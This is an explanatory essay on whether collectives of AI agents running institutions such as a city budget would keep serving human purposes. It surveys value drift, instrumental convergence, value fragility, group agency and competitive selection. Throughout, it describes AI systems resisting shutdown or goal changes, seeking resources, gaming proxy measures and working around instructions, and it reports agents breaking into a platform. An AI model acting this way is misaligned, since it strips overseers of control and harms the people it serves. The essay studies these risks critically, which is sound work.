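# Would an artificial collective intelligence that replaces human thinking still serve human purposes?

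## What the question asks

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or make decisions in ways its members could not alone. Biologists use the term for ant colonies, political scientists for juries and electorates, and computer scientists for online encyclopedias. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking in any group that did intellectual work. Companies and governments now give some of that work to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can plan, use software and act with little supervision. Several agents often share one job. Groups of agents may come to do most of the thinking that people and their institutions do now. The question is whether these groups would still serve what people want, or whether the agents' goals or people's own values would shift until the groups no longer did.

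### From the scribe to the agent collective

The Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest formal result about group judgement in 1785. Suppose each member of a jury reaches the right verdict with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of a three-person jury is then right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, and the majority of a 101-person jury is right about 98% of the time. This gain depends on jurors being right more often than wrong, and on their mistakes not coinciding. If all 101 are wrong on the same cases, the majority is no more accurate than a single juror. Shared mistakes are a concern for AI agents because many of them are copies of one model and may go wrong on the same cases.

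But counting votes is a small part of what human groups do. Most of their ability comes from dividing up work and keeping records. *Superminds Test* (2026) points to Wikipedia and open-source software as examples of groups that routinely outdo their best individual member. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives a much older example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy as a whole. He could do his part correctly all his life, and the system was still "functionally more intelligent than he was".

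People have lived inside systems they don't understand for about five thousand years, so incomprehension by itself can't be the worry. The scribe's system may not have been good for the people who grew the grain, but people filled every position in it. They did the counting and the carrying, and they could do either badly or refuse.

An artificial collective is a group of AI agents that together produce results no single agent produces. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of four agents that complete a financial analysis none of them could do alone. Agent A divides the job and assigns the parts. Agent B searches for market news and corporate filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D, which can run code, looks for trends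 in those figures. Agent A then combines the results in a summary.

That is an engineered workflow with a central coordinator. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) contrasts such workflows with open-ended societies of agents, where many agents share an environment and any coordination has to arise from local interaction. The best-known such environment is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The same survey reports that larger communities of agents do better than smaller ones, but with clearly diminishing returns, and that they get harder to coordinate as they grow.

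There may be no clear moment when a loose network of agents gains general ability. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best coalitions of agents can do, how fast new collaborations yield new kinds of ability, and whether stable, densely connected clusters form in the record of which agents deal with which. The network might also hire human experts for narrow jobs, or for work that needs a physical presence, while the agents alone set the objectives and coordinate the effort. They count this as a weaker version of a network with general ability. This case is uncomfortable because the human experts could all be busy and well paid while no person decides what the work is for, so their involvement settles little about whether the network serves human purposes.

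### Why the prospect is live

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how AI might develop after it reaches human level. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. They compare superintelligence with a group instead, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, larger models and more data; new kinds of algorithm; AI that speeds up AI research; and large groups of cooperating agents.

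The group route is hard to dismiss because it needs no further improvement in any single model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper per unit of computation, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms get about 3 times more efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power. At that rate, effective computing power grows by a factor of ten billion in ten years. For every AI instance that can run today, that is enough to run more than one per living human. Even if individual models stall at roughly human level, a developer could still run millions of them and organise them into something like firms or markets. Unlike human workers, digital workers can be copied exactly, share memories, and communicate with enough bandwidth that an AI chief executive could more or less literally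 talk to every employee.

The report presents a decade of growth at that pace as an extrapolation. Bigger groups also need more energy and more orchestration, and nobody yet knows which kinds of task they would handle much better than their members do. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether a group of near-identical language models gains anything from being a group, and Condorcet's condition is relevant again here. They note that the gains in today's agent groups often come from working in parallel and not from real specialisation.

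The report deliberately says little about whether such a group would serve anyone. It assumes that researchers will solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, well enough, and it acknowledges that this is a major assumption. Genewein and colleagues do consider a stricter definition of superintelligence, under which adding a large group of people to the system would not change its performance. They set it aside, partly because people would still have to use the system to get outputs that people find worthwhile. That reason holds as long as people are the ones using the system, which is the point in doubt here.

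Tomašev and colleagues add an economic reason to expect groups of AI agents. A single frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, narrower agents and need ways to route work among them. General ability might then arrive as a "state of affairs", an economy of agents in which people mainly coordinate and check the work.

Evans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of intelligence. In their account, no earlier leap came from a better individual brain. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy turned social intelligence into infrastructure. They expect the next leap to come from groups that mix people and AIs, with one person directing many agents, one AI serving many people, and shifting combinations of the two, which they call centaurs. Their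 experimental evidence comes from single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an argument among several perspectives in their working notes, and when the researchers strengthened this pattern, they found that it accounted for part of the models' advantage on hard problems.

This is decent evidence that argument helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence about societies of billions of interacting agents. A historical pattern with four or five examples could also continue in more than one way. When Evans and colleagues write that humans remain in the loop, they are describing what they want people to build at least as much as what they predict.

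### Extending and replacing

A system can include people and still replace human thinking, as when a network makes the judgements itself and hires people for odd jobs. A centaur, which is a human and a machine working as a team, extends human thinking because the person still makes the judgements, with better tools.

The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest draws a related distinction in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025). Guest defines AI broadly, as any relationship in which an artefact seems to take over some human cognitive labour, so even an alarm clock counts. Guest then sorts these relationships by their effect on people. Enhancement is beneficial and builds skill. For example, an abacus is useless without someone who can work it, and practice with one improves mental arithmetic. Replacement is neutral and leaves skill unchanged, as when an adult who can already add uses a calculator,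 though Guest elsewhere calls that case "likely enhancement", so the border is not sharp. Displacement is harmful and removes skill or stops it from forming, as when a child who has not yet learned to add uses the same calculator.

The label therefore applies to a person's relationship with a device, not to the device itself. By that standard, Guest seems too quick to class language models for essay writing, image generators and companion chatbots as displacement without exception. If the effect of a calculator depends on who is using it, the effect of a language model should too. A writer who has a model check a finished draft is using it differently from a student who hands in its output.

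"Replacing" here covers both what Guest calls replacement and what Guest calls displacement. The word describes where the judgement takes place and leaves open whether that is bad. Guest's concern with skill still applies, because people who can't do a piece of work usually can't check it. Guest quotes an observation from the history of spaceflight that a cosmonaut who only monitors automatic equipment loses the abilities needed when it fails. By contrast, Katherine Johnson had calculated trajectories by hand at NASA, so when the agency moved to electronic computers and staff called her to check the machine's answer, she was able to do it.

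A city budget shows how one arrangement can gradually become the other. At first the finance office uses AI to reconcile accounts, forecast tax receipts and draft tables. Councillors argue over the tables and vote. Chu (2026) observes in *Between Hype and Reality* that local governments are already using AI, with results only as strong as the workers and operations that support it. Widigan (2026) argues in *AI can accelerate municipal finance. It cannot own the numbers* that AI can work overnight and take on a large volume of administrative work, but cannot sit at the council table.

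Some years later, the same city might have an agent in every department that bids for money. Another agent forecasts revenue, and a third trades the bids off against the forecast and adopts the result. In a less dramatic version, councillors receive a finished nine-hundred-page budget and have one evening to approve it. They still sit around Widigan's table and vote, but they no longer make the judgements behind the budget. No single step towards this need look like a surrender, and a legal test that checked only whether the council had voted would not detect the change.

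How near this is depends on the place. City governments in the United States remain cautious, which Royal (2026), in *Cities taking cautious stance on AI, panelists say*, links to varying public perception. The United Arab Emirates is moving faster. Its federal government aims to convert half of its operations, services and tasks to agent-driven models within two years, according to ANI (2026) in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*. The programme covers strategy, foresight and policy as well as routine services. Seventeen partners have since joined, according to Gokulan in *UAE's next AI leap*. The official line is "Human leads, AI enables", which describes extending human thinking rather than replacing it. But the target is a share of operations, which can't show whether officials still make the judgments in them.

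### Four tests of service

"Does it serve the city?" combines several questions. Four tests separate them. These tests are working distinctions for this inquiry, not a standard scheme from the literature.

- **Origin**: did the system's goals come from people?
- **Benefit**: are the results good by people's own values?
- **Responsiveness**: does the system change course when people do?
- **Endorsement**: would informed people approve of it, if the system had not itself shaped them to approve?

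The budget agents could pass any of these and fail another. Suppose the council tells them to improve the handling of residents' complaints, and measures success by how fast complaints close. That speed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the council wants. The agents move money to a team that closes complaints quickly but fixes little. The system passes on origin because the goal came from people, but it fails on benefit because residents are worse off.

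Conversely, people can benefit from a goal that no person set. For example, the agents might find that old water mains are about to fail and divert money to replace them, though nobody asked them to. Residents who learn of it are delighted. Anyone who finds this a little troubling despite the benefit probably thinks that where a goal comes from matters for its own sake. Someone who doesn't may regard a goal's origin as just a rough guide to whether it benefits people.

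Responsiveness and benefit can diverge over time, because a decision that serves people well now may be hard to change when they want something else. Suppose the agents build an excellent budget around roads and lock in low prices by signing fifteen-year contracts with the suppliers' agents. Six years later, the city elects a council that wants buses. The budget served the city's earlier priorities well, but the contracts now prevent anyone from changing it. Of the four tests, responsiveness is the one a city could most easily run deliberately, by changing an instruction and seeing whether spending changes.

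Endorsement is the hardest to assess. Suppose the agents that set a city's budget follow every survey of residents closely, and also write the summaries from which residents learn what the budget does. If approval rises each year, the cause might be good budgets or flattering summaries, and the approval rating would look the same either way. Telling the two apart would require residents with an independent account of the budget, which may be hard to find in a city where agents do most of the thinking.

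Two complications affect all of the tests. First, people in a city disagree, so a budget can serve one district's purposes at another's expense. "Human purposes" here means what people aim at and care about, individually and together, including aims they would adopt on reflection. Second, the collective has to be compared with human councils, which also pursue bad proxies, sign foolish contracts and exaggerate their successes in newsletters. A collective of agents that sometimes failed a test might still do better than the council it replaced, so showing that it is imperfect isn't enough to reject it.

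### Where drift can occur

A system might pass all four tests in its first year and fail some in its tenth because of value drift. Value drift happens when the values that guide a person, a society or a machine change without those who held the earlier values choosing the change. If residents debate for a year and decide they prefer buses, they have changed their minds, which is not drift. Drift can enter through the machines' goals, people's own values, or the competition that selects which systems survive.

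**The machines' goals.** Goal drift is value drift in which an agent or group of agents moves away from the goal it was given. In a group, it need not begin in any one member. Drawing on philosophical work about group agency, both Tomašev and colleagues and Genewein and colleagues hold that a group of agents may have aims distinct from those of its members, much as a company can follow a policy that no employee favours. In the budget example, each department's agent might argue for its own department exactly as instructed, and the city might still end up with inflated bids and a revenue forecast stretched to fit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that even if safety training produced perfectly aligned individual agents, the way they are organised could still make the group fail. Agents in complementary roles may work from inconsistent understandings of the task. They may agree too early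 on a wrong answer, or pass errors along by reusing one another's intermediate results. Denser connections between agents speed up coordination and the correction of errors, but also let errors spread more easily. Some of these failures are malfunctions rather than changes of goal, and an outside observer may struggle to tell which has happened.

Evans and colleagues propose a remedy at the same level, institutional alignment, which relies on fixed roles, norms and mutual checks. The dominant training method has people rate a model's answers and adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. In government, an AI system at the labour department might audit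 a company's hiring algorithm, and one in the judicial branch might review risk assessments made by another in the executive branch. In the city, one agent would draft the budget and another, with separately specified values, would audit it.

The proposal fits the diagnosis well, since faults of organisation call for better organisation. But it has always mattered somewhat who fills the roles in a court. Judges can lose their posts, and jurors have to live under the law they apply. An auditing agent built from the same model as the drafting agent may also miss the same errors, so Condorcet's condition matters here too. Somebody also has to write the roles and keep the power to rewrite them. Genewein and colleagues still list how to steer groups of agents as an open question, so institutional alignment is better described as a research programme than as an existing solution.

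Evidence about the machines' goals comes from philosophical argument about what capable systems would pursue, experiments on groups of agents, and records of systems in use. As *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out, agents built on language models communicate in ordinary language, so researchers can read their exchanges and question them, which they cannot do with ant colonies. The answers are useful leads, but an agent's explanation of what its group did may be wrong.

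**People's own values.** Residents who for ten years see the budget only through the agents' summaries may come to care about whatever the summaries measure. Councillors who never weigh a library against a clinic may lose the ability to do so, and later the sense that the choice was theirs. If people's values shift to match the system's output, the results will look good by those values and the system will look responsive to people's wishes, so only the endorsement test could still reveal a problem. Experiments on people who let AI think for them and the record of earlier social changes both offer relevant evidence. The experiments are better at showing changes in skill, confidence or opinion over weeks than changes in values over decades. The historical record covers decades but lacks a control group.

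**Which systems survive competition.** Competition between AI systems can reduce human influence even if no agent's goals and no person's values change. Suppose two firms sell budget systems. One firm's agents stop and wait whenever a councillor has a question, while the other's finish overnight. If cities with the faster system save money and attract employers, other cities will copy them, and after some years nearly every city will use the kind that doesn't wait, even if nobody preferred that outcome. Genewein and colleagues describe the same pressure among states, where sustained rivalry favours technologies that make a state more competitive, "irrespective of their implications for human welfare". A related worry is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on people.

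Formal models can show what selection would do under assumed costs, and history can show how often rivalry has overridden what people wanted. Whether the patient system is at a disadvantage depends on what actual buyers prefer, and it could even have an advantage. For example, residents might trust cities whose agents stop for questions, and lenders might charge those cities less.

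## Philosophical arguments on whether machines would have purposes of their own

The agents in the city budget got their goals from people. Long before anyone could build such agents, philosophers were asking whether more capable machines would keep the goals people gave them, so most of their arguments concern one very intelligent machine. Some of these arguments apply equally well to a group of agents, while others become weaker or stronger.

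### Any goal, and the same means

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two claims that later writers mostly either build on or attack. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent pursues for its own sake). By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. These skills can be applied to almost any goal, so a machine could plan brilliantly and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

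Bostrom argues that an intelligent machine could have a goal like counting sand, against the objection that it would notice the goal is pointless. He uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man's indifference may well be irrational, but he could still be excellent at scheduling his operations for Tuesdays. Even if some moral facts would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might be excellent at planning and still lack what it needs to understand them that way. There are exceptions, since a very simple system couldn't hold very complex goals, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent.

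Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is hard to fault as a claim about which goals are possible, but it doesn't establish which are likely. Bostrom also guessed that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human-like ones. That guess now looks poor, because developers got broadly capable systems by training them on enormous amounts of human writing, and nobody has done so by starting with a goal like counting sand.

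The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi can't do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even though it doesn't value its own existence. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because it would calculate fewer digits if someone gave it a different one. It has a reason to acquire resources such as computers, and to improve its technology and reasoning, because these would help it calculate more digits. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to cure malaria. Even a modest goal may not prevent this behavior. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep using spare resources to recount them, as long as further checks had no downside.

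Bostrom's qualifications matter a good deal for groups of agents. An agent that competes with others of similar power may find that expansion is not worthwhile, and he admits that nobody fully understands these strategic complications. He also lists cases in which an agent has reason to change its final goal. If others can inspect its goals, for instance, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal because nobody would deal with it otherwise. Agents that bargain constantly might do this often, though a machine without rivals would rarely need to. Where software agents copy themselves and swap memories, he suggests that tracking goals may make more sense than tracking individuals. For example, a city that shut down a faulty budget agent would achieve little if the replacement read its aims from the same shared memory.

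### From what would help to what an agent will do

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) objects to the convergence thesis's step from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, he argues, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments for catastrophe need the stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish it.

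The most ambitious of these arguments is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut itself down, which leaves it in one state forever, or walk into a room where it can settle in any of three states. Each of the four states carries a different reward. If the rewards are shuffled at random, the highest is in the room three times out of four. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying on and, by the same reasoning, whatever keeps more options open.

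Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose Dreamland, and making them safe would be easy. A sophisticated agent might recognise that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, but then the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Developers also don't choose goals by shuffling rewards.

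That seems right, and it means the catastrophic conclusion needs a longer argument. But it is less reassuring about the city, because budget agents could stop serving people without wanting power over anyone. They might pad their reserves a little or treat each new instruction from the council as a disruption to work around, as departments full of people with ordinary values do. Either would fail the test of responsiveness.

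### Why a nearly right goal may not be enough

A further argument is that giving machines roughly the goals people intend isn't good enough, because human value is fragile. The standard statement is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which argues that any future that doesn't inherit human morals in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". In one of his examples, a machine that lacked people's dislike of boredom but got everything else right might replay one perfect experience for ever.

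Leaving one thing out of a machine's goal could do a lot of damage. For example, a new district needs houses and a water supply, and the budget for both is 10. If x is spent on houses and y on water, the district is worth √(xy). A machine designed to maximize only houses would spend all 10 on them, so y would be 0 and the district would be worth 0.

| Houses (x) | Water (y) | What the machine counts | What the district is worth |
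|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once someone aims at it. The proxy works at first, because every extra house from 2 up to 5 makes the district better. The sixth house makes it worse by only about 0.1, while the tenth makes it worse by 3. Anyone who tested the machine early, or stopped it slightly late, would see nothing alarming.

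The result also depends on the formula. If the district were worth √x + √y, spending everything on houses would give about 3.2, compared with 4.5 for the best split, a loss of less than a third. If it were worth x + y, there would be no loss. Whether value is fragile therefore depends on how the things people care about combine, and the case for fragility is strongest if several of them are each essential to a good life, as water is to a house.

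Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this happens in general. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a floor. The machine's fixed objective counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises when any of those J rises. If the machine settles into a final state, every attribute it doesn't count is at its floor. Otherwise it could lower an uncounted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a counted one, as happened with the water.

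Their main theorem goes further. Under two conditions, the machine will eventually push the person's well-being to or below any given level, however low. First, for every such level, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good must be compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or bad. Second, some attribute the objective leaves out must be able to fall low enough. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some incomplete objective. The houses don't illustrate this result, since the district's worth can't fall below zero.

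The theorem applies to a machine that pursues one fixed objective without limit while nobody steps in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes help. The first is to have the machine hold constant everything its objective leaves out. Each gain on the objective is then a real gain, though in practice nobody can list everything that ought to stay constant. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it names what matters most at the time. In the district, they would tell the machine to build houses at 2 and 8 and stop it at 5 and 5. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, leaves people free to revise its objective, and changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The last condition would be hard to meet with agents that use up a whole budget overnight.

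In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how widely the fragility argument applies. Two sets of values can agree in familiar situations but diverge when a powerful optimiser searches a vastly larger space of possibilities. The world that scores highest on one set might then be no better than a random arrangement of matter by the other. This reasoning also applies to humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with one blissful experience on repeat, which Yudkowsky thinks would destroy everything of worth. The argument implies that most people's values, if optimised this powerfully, would be catastrophic by other people's standards, and even by the standards they themselves held before reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, but he thinks avoiding it requires qualifying the premises or showing that human values would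 converge on reflection.

People live alongside others whose values they don't share, and Carlsmith attributes much of this to the balance of power. Nobody can optimise the whole world for their own values, so the results of doing so remain untested. A world of many AI agents might keep such a balance, but those agents might all be indifferent to people, who would then need some real power of their own to have a place in it.

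In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith grants that intense optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would go badly, but asks why anyone should build machines with such goals. He argues that a machine that follows instructions and refuses certain kinds of action only has to behave well in the situations it meets, which leaves more room for error. Similarly, a program can sort photographs of cats reliably without seeing cats exactly as people do. He concedes that a machine might find a harmful route that none of its refusals cover. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on the refusals of smarter-than-human systems with strange motives.

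### The case that machines only borrow goals

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) rejects the idea of a machine bent on one final goal. He argues that a living thing must constantly rebuild itself or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. Natural selection has given organisms quick internal signals of what helps or harms them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Human values grew out of layers of such mechanisms. So did the appetite for status and power, because organisms compete for resources.

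Language models have no such history. They produce answers for others, and their goals come from a user's prompt. If the electricity fails, a model stops and does nothing to restore it. Developers and users select models for usefulness, which in Heylighen's view makes the models submissive. He worries more about chatbots that confirm unwell people's delusions than about chatbots that try to rule.

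He also denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together from the same text. A model builds its answer out of plausible continuations, and most published writing condemns murder and theft. A model asked for a design that maximises paperclip production will describe materials and machinery, because feeding people into the factory isn't a plausible next step in any plan it has learned from. On this view, learned values filter each intermediate step, so instrumental reasoning never reaches monstrous means.

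Heylighen's last argument is that a machine guided only by a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, would have to compare more courses of action than any computer could examine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, allows 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers of 500 words. An open-ended aim such as removing every obstacle to paperclip production makes the problem even harder, because the obstacles range from termites to sunspots. Heylighen holds that intelligence has to ignore nearly everything, and that it needs a rich set of values to know what to ignore.

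The arithmetic is sound, but it only rules out a perfect maximiser, and a machine could be a concern without being one. By Heylighen's own estimate, a chess game has about 30⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, yet chess programs beat every human player by searching promising lines and estimating the rest. A firm can dominate its market without a complete list of possible obstacles, such as termites. The machine that built houses without water only had to keep moving money in one direction.

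The biological argument also leaves part of Bostrom's argument unanswered, because Bostrom doesn't assume that a machine would have a drive to survive. The machine calculating pi has a reason to stay on whether or not it has such a drive, and so does an agent that got its goal from a prompt an hour ago. The question therefore depends almost entirely on whether learned values reliably rule out harmful means. Heylighen has a point here, and Thorstad gives a small example. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it included the right moral reasons.

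This shows that the model understood what people value, but a model can understand a value without acting on it. Carlsmith accepts this distinction. He thinks that because models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, those concepts are likelier to shape what they do. That is plausible, but a model has nothing to gain by giving the bad answer to a question in a chat. Developers now also train agents by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which can favour steps that work even if a decent person would not take them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though they could presumably have explained why this was wrong.

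### Goals passed from agent to agent

In Heylighen's account the prompt comes from a person, but in a collective it often comes from another agent. Suppose a council asks for libraries that are more useful to teenagers. A planning agent turns this into a goal of more visits by under-18s, and tells the agent that manages the buildings to increase card swipes between three and six o'clock. That agent asks a third to find the cheapest way, and the third proposes free phone charging by the entrance. Each agent got its goal from the council or another agent, and each translation is defensible, yet the last agent's instructions contain nothing about whether any teenager is better off. The system still passes the test of origin, but only in the weak sense that a person started the chain.

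*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a reason to think small mistakes of this kind could matter a lot. In its central example, an agent can wait at a useful halfway point or go on to the real goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but is followed by a long unproductive period. Suppose the designers mistakenly reward the halfway point too, at one-twentieth of M. If M is 1,000 and each trip to the goal takes 1,000 steps, including the unproductive period, then waiting earns 50 per step and repeated trips earn about 1 per step. The agent therefore does best by staying at the halfway point for ever.

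The example concerns one agent with a faulty reward, so applying it to a chain of agents is an analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, because the whole job of an agent that receives only a subtask is, by design, to reach a halfway point.

However, a chain of delegated tasks need not drift from its original aim. The agent that sets a subtask can check the result against the larger aim, and a planning agent that understands what libraries are for might reject the charging station. Human organisations also delegate through long chains, and clerks occasionally notice when an instruction no longer makes sense. Heylighen makes an exception for agents that can copy themselves with variations, since selection among the copies could give them values that no user chose.

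### Goals that no member has

The best-known defence of the idea that a group's aims can differ from its members' is *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. A puzzle about voting shows how this difference can arise. Suppose three agents advise a city whose rule is to replace a bridge if it is unsafe, the money is available and nothing is more urgent.

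| | Unsafe? | Money available? | Nothing more urgent? | Replace the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, yet every agent opposes replacing the bridge. If the group votes on the conclusion, it keeps the bridge even though majorities accepted every condition, which breaks the city's rule. If it votes on the conditions and then applies the rule, it replaces a bridge that none of its members wants to replace. A group that has to stand by its earlier judgements will often need to use the second method, so its aims depend on its procedure as well as on its members.

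The group may well be more accurate than its members, and there is nothing sinister about their disagreement. Suppose that the agents judge independently, that each condition had a 50% chance of holding before they judged it, and that each agent is right 90% of the time. A two-to-one vote then makes each condition 90% likely, and all three hold with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the group is probably right and all three agents are probably wrong. If each agent is right only 60% of the time, the probability that all three conditions hold falls to 0.6³, or about 0.22, and the group is probably wasting the city's money.

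So the case for trusting language models, which considers them one at a time, doesn't settle whether to trust a collective of them. The case for fear is weaker for the same reason, since a good procedure might get useful work out of agents with rather odd goals. Inspection is also harder, because an inspector who questioned the three agents would hear all three object to the new bridge. To learn what the group was aiming at, the inspector would have to study the rule that combines their votes.

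Like the machine calculating pi, a group that holds a stable aim, plans for it and replaces members that fail has instrumental reasons to protect its resources and resist reorganisation. Ministries and companies do this even when no employee's survival is at stake. In the bridge case, at least, people wrote the rule and can change it. If the agents could rewrite it themselves, the collective might pursue aims that no person and no single agent had chosen.

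## Arguments from competition between systems

In selection, whatever grows or spreads faster becomes a larger share of the whole. This can change which values govern a society even if nobody changes their mind. One example would be AI agents that finish a council's budget overnight displacing agents that wait for councillors' questions.

### A small advantage over a long time

Suppose systems that serve people hold 99% of the world's factories, computers and money. They spend some of their income on things people want, such as clinics and holidays, and reinvest the rest, so their holdings grow by 9% each period. The other systems hold 1%, spend nothing on people, reinvest everything and grow by 10%. The ratio of the second group's holdings to the first's starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.10/1.09 each period, so the two groups draw level after t = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10/1.09), or about 503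 periods. If the serving systems spend more on people and grow by only 5%, this takes about 99 periods.

| Periods | Share of the systems that reinvest everything, if serving systems grow 9% | The same share, if serving systems grow 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 1.6% | 9% |
| 100 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 200 | 6% | 99% |
| 500 | 49% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | almost 100% |

Every system in the table keeps its original goal, and only the share controlled by systems with each goal changes. The shift is easy to miss because, in the milder case, the systems that serve human purposes still hold more than 97% after 100 periods.

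If a period is a year, the crossover at 503 periods is five centuries away, but periods could be much shorter. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites economic models in which an economy of copyable minds might double every few weeks. At 10% growth per period, doubling takes about 7.3 periods, so in an economy that doubled every month, 503 periods would pass in under six years and 99 periods in about 14 months.

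The arithmetic assumes that one group keeps the same advantage for hundreds of periods. Growth of 9% over 503 periods multiplies holdings about seven billion billion times, so anyone confined to Earth would run out of resources long before the crossover. The faster case is easier to believe, since 5% growth over 99 periods multiplies holdings only 125 times. There may also be no single scale of competitiveness. Carlsmith points out in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

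In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives another reason why selection looks weak at present. Technology has changed so quickly that a practice that gives an advantage at one stage may stop doing so at the next, before it has spread everywhere. He notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks makes them less competitive, yet no rival has displaced them as a result. He expects selection pressure to return if technological change slows down, or if population growth brings income per person back towards subsistence.

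Competition could also favour systems that serve people well, since these should attract customers and grow if people do the buying. Carlsmith replies that markets meet the wishes of whoever has money. Competition may well favour such systems while people's money pays for most purchases, but if machines come to hold most of the money, the market will serve machines just as efficiently.

### What competition might remove

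In the growth example, serving people puts a system at a disadvantage, but the example doesn't cover which parts of life competition would eliminate. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two scenarios involving uploads, which are human minds scanned from brains and run as software.

In the first scenario, an upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts finds it cheaper to rent an arithmetic module than to keep the skill. Then it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and later an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. Some uploads keep doing things for themselves, as people still knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. This could eventually produce an immensely rich economy of modules in which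 nothing is conscious. Bostrom worries that nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth, though he does not object to minds running on silicon.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People joke, dance, play games and look after friends partly because these habits once helped their ancestors reproduce. Competition in a different environment might reward only long hours of dull work on tiny improvements in output.

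Bostrom thinks present comforts are a poor guide to what would survive competition. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, and the population has grown slowly because most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, for example by donating constantly to sperm banks. Among uploaded minds, however, even a few who liked copying themselves could soon outnumber the rest. Copies can multiply exponentially, while a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light gains resources only as a power of time. Income per mind would then fall until it barely paid for the computer the mind ran on.

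Play might survive as a form of advertising, like the peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts this, because minds that copy themselves have no mates to impress, and a lender who can audit a borrower doesn't need displays of wealth such as an expensive watch. Some displays are also worthless to everyone else, as in the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, where rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying wealth.

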